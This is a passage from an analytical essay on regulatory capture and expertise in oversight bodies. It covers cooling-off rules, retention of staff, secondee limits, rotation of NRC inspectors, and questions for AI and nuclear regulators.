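A longer restriction achieves little in the model because people can avoid it by earning less. Extending it to two years would nearly double the salary they are prepared to give up to avoid it. They cannot avoid monitoring by earning less.

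The result for monitoring depends heavily on an assumption, however. In the model, an official who shows leniency *l* expects to pay a cost of ½*γl*²*z*, where *z* is her potential salary and *γ* rises with monitoring. If leniency increases the value of her future job at a constant rate *k*, she does best by choosing

*l* = *k*/(*γz*).

Doubling *γ* then halves *l* regardless of what is in the payroll records. The 50.3% figure therefore follows mostly from the shape the researchers chose for the cost, and it doesn't indicate how an agency would double that cost in practice.

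The recruitment figures are also uncertain. The researchers assumed that a 1% fall in the value of a government career reduces recruitment by 0.25%, and they counted recruits without considering their quality. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, gives different figures, estimating that abolishing the restriction would increase leniency by almost 3% and recruitment by 0.07%. The effect on recruitment is tiny in both versions, which is some evidence against the common fear that a short restriction on lobbying deters recruits.

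Earlier studies disagree about whether these rules keep people out of the private sector. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, Law and Long (2012) found that state laws had a limited effect on public utility commissioners, and Strickland (2020) found the same for state legislators, but Cain and Drutman (2014) found a significant effect on congressional staff.

A ban on working in the industry would be much more expensive for recruits than a ban on lobbying. Suppose an AI researcher could earn £400,000 at a company but takes a job at a testing institute for £145,000. Two years there would cost her £510,000 in lost pay. If the ban then kept her out of work for a year, she would lose another £400,000, increasing her loss by almost 80%. Someone who stayed for ten years would lose £2.55 million in pay, and the same year out of work would add only 16%. The ban would protect the institute's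 independence, but it would mainly deter people who want to work there for a short time.

The state could pay her £145,000 during the wait, but that would add half again to the salary cost of a two-year appointment. A wait would make no sense for a secondee, who has to be able to go straight back. Japan's no-return rule avoids much of this cost because it covers only government bodies that promote nuclear power.

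De Chiara and Schwarz doubt that one cooling-off period can suit many different agencies and industries. The length should depend on what the official reported, as with the conditional ban in their model. An inspector who found serious faults at a company could then join it soon. If an inspector writes several reports, it's better to base the wait on the early ones, since otherwise the company can try to win the inspector over before the reports that count.

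This would preserve more of the benefits of movement but could create new problems. An inspector who wants a job might exaggerate faults to shorten the wait, although this cannot happen in the main version of the model, where inspectors cannot invent evidence. A company might neglect safety so that inspectors find something and it can hire them. If a government removes the legal way to reward officials, some companies may turn to bribes.

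### Keeping skill inside the body

None of these rules helps an overseer whose career staff cannot do the work. It needs to give skilled staff a reason to stay, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) seems to have done so for a time. FEDweek reports that the NRC's inspector general found the agency "effective at retaining staff to address critical skills shortfalls", and credited measures such as its system for raising salaries and its flexible working hours. But hiring someone took 148 days on average, and a third of the staff were eligible to retire, twice the share across government.

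A specialist career is also vulnerable to decisions made elsewhere in government. In mid-2025 the NRC was under a hiring freeze and expected to lose about 10.8% of its staff that fiscal year, more than in previous years. At that rate, a team of 20 that could not replace its losses would have about 14 people left after three years. Argentina, by contrast, had plenty of civilian defence experts but no permanent career to keep them in the ministry.

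Higher pay may be affordable if only a few people need it. If Britain's AI Security Institute raised the salaries of 30 leading evaluators from £145,000 to £300,000, it would spend £4.65 million more a year before pensions and taxes, about 7% of its recent budget of £66 million. It may be harder to persuade the rest of the civil service that these 30 people deserve an exception. Industry would also still attract them, since companies could offer several times as much.

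Governments can make the industry pay for this through a levy or fees. The NRC charges companies for inspectors' time, which funds expertise but also gives the companies a reason to want fewer hours of inspection. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) allows some nuclear fuel sites with a single resident inspector to go ten working days in a row without an inspector present. The limit was six until June 2025. The stated reasons for this flexibility include less travel and lower fees.

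A limit on the proportion of borrowed staff is easy to announce but may miss the posts that matter. A regulator with 200 employees and a 20% limit on secondees can still take 40 of them and put 30 in its licensing department. Totals can mislead, as in Brazil's defence ministry, where civilians gained many senior posts without gaining control of policy. A separate limit for each type of decision would work better, although it could leave posts empty in a specialism where nobody else is available. No study in this literature appears to have measured how such a limit affects the quality of decisions.

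Requiring career staff to lead and sign off every review addresses more of the problem. Those staff can notice when a secondee is going easy on an employer, and they keep practising the work themselves. HMRC defended its use of tax secondees by saying that senior officials directed them closely. But sign-off doesn't help if the person signing has barely looked at the work, as was usual among supervisors at the US patent office.

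To check an analysis properly, career staff would have to repeat at least part of it. If a regulator carries out 20 reviews a year, each taking 50 days of work, and a career reviewer repeats the most important fifth of each one, the checking takes 200 days a year, roughly one full-time post. That is a modest commitment for a regulator that already has someone capable of doing it, but one that doesn't would first have to train someone for several years.

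### Finding people who make different mistakes

Career staff who trained in the industry may still share its assumptions. A regulator can instead use academics as reviewers, since they usually have no employer in the sector to return to. But many academics know little about how companies run their equipment, and some depend on those companies for research money.

Regulators can also borrow staff from one another. The UK Competition Network's *Secondment Principles* set out how the Competition and Markets Authority and the regulators of sectors such as energy and water can do this. A regulator can borrow investigators for a single raid on a company's offices, an economist for part of a case, or someone to work as an ordinary member of staff for a fixed period. These staff return to another public body, so they have less reason to please the company under investigation.

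The network's members agreed to consider each request seriously, but a lender can weigh its own workload and offer advice or training instead. It can also ask the borrower to pay the secondee's costs. Secondments can be part-time. Both sides need to arrange confidentiality and any security clearance.

Lending staff between regulators works for competition cases because investigators and economists do similar work in different industries. An energy regulator can probably lend an economist to a telecoms regulator, but neither is likely to have a spare specialist in training AI models. Lending also doesn't increase the number of experts. For very specialised work, a foreign counterpart may be the only other public body with the right people. But it may want to protect its own country's companies, and security rules may prevent it from seeing the evidence.

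An overseer can get a second opinion on every important decision, so that the check doesn't depend on someone first suspecting a problem. In the earlier example, adding an independent outsider to a skilled insider halved the share of missed faults. The second reviewer must use different methods as well as work for a different organisation. Japan had two official reviews of each reactor before Fukushima, but both relied on the same guides. Second opinions take time, which companies waiting for a licence will resent, and the overseer still needs someone who can decide between experts who disagree.

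### Moving inspectors between sites

The NRC's resident inspectors work at nuclear sites full-time and live nearby. They may come to see problems as the site's managers do, or stop noticing faults they pass every day. Rotation deals with both risks by bringing in a new inspector. The NRC (2013) limited inspectors to seven years at one site.

In September 2025 the agency raised the limit to ten years. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling the posts. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025), Hanson supported the change because the old limit forced inspectors to relocate at least every seven years. But the hiring freeze and high attrition would have made the posts hard to fill under any limit.

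If every inspector stayed as long as allowed, a seven-year limit would force about 14 in every 100 to move each year, and a ten-year limit would force 10. Under the ten-year limit, inspectors would have been at their site for an average of five years instead of three and a half. Fewer moves would also mean less time spent on handovers, since the NRC aims to have the old and new inspectors at fuel sites work together for about three months. But someone new would examine each site less often.

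The NRC has other ways of keeping inspectors objective. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires them to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Managers are supposed to watch each inspector at work once a year and consider whether the inspector independently verifies what the company says. The rules define objectivity as freedom from both antagonism and partiality towards a company, and managers ask the company for its opinion of the inspections. This feedback could expose an unfair inspector, but it could also make a strict one more cautious.

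These arrangements have not all worked smoothly. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated inconsistent guidance on inspectors' tours and objectivity. The NRC (2026) rated its measure of "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" red for 2025, one of three red ratings among 17 measures. The measure's name suggests that it concerns inspectors' exposure to other sites, so the rating doesn't show that any inspectors were biased.

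The NRC is also reducing visits by inspectors from outside the site. Under changes announced in March 2026, it will keep at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant but make its regional inspections smaller and less frequent. One team inspection, which looks at how companies find and fix their own problems, will take place every three years with two fewer members, according to the NRC. Fewer outsiders will therefore check for what resident inspectors have missed, even as those inspectors can stay longer.

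The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the longer tours and other changes affect recruitment and retention. They did not ask whether inspectors find fewer faults in their ninth year than in their third, though choosing the right limit requires knowing this. The NRC might be able to find out by comparing resident inspectors' findings with those of visiting teams at the same plants.

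The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) includes an anonymous survey for inspectors who leave the programme, and one of the reasons they can select is that management promotes industry over adequate safety. The answers could be useful evidence, and any overseer could run a similar survey cheaply, though it would reach only people who had already decided to leave.

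Unlike inspectors who stay too long, embedded evaluators at AI companies have so far had too little time. Some of the first pilots at OpenAI last only weeks or months, so evaluators may have to leave before they know where to look.

### Five questions for an oversight body

An MP, auditor or journalist can ask the same questions of a defence ministry, a nuclear regulator or an AI institute.

1. **Who frames the question?** If a company or its secondees decide what a review covers, career staff can check every answer correctly and still miss the main danger. An AI institute should be able to name a risk that it chose to test without a company suggesting it.
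2. **Who could rerun the analysis?** The body should be able to name someone with no current tie to the company who has the skill, data and equipment to repeat the most important part. It should also be able to say when that person last did so.
3. **Who signs?** It matters whether the person is a member of the career staff, and also how often he or she has sent a review back or changed its conclusion.
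4. **Where do those people work next?** The answer should cover junior technical staff and secondees as well as senior officials, and link their next jobs to the decisions they worked on.
5. **What happens if the lender withdraws its staff?** If licence reviews would stop within a month, the lender has power over the regulator even if it never threatens to use it. An AI institute with no secondees should answer the same question about a company that withdraws access to its models.
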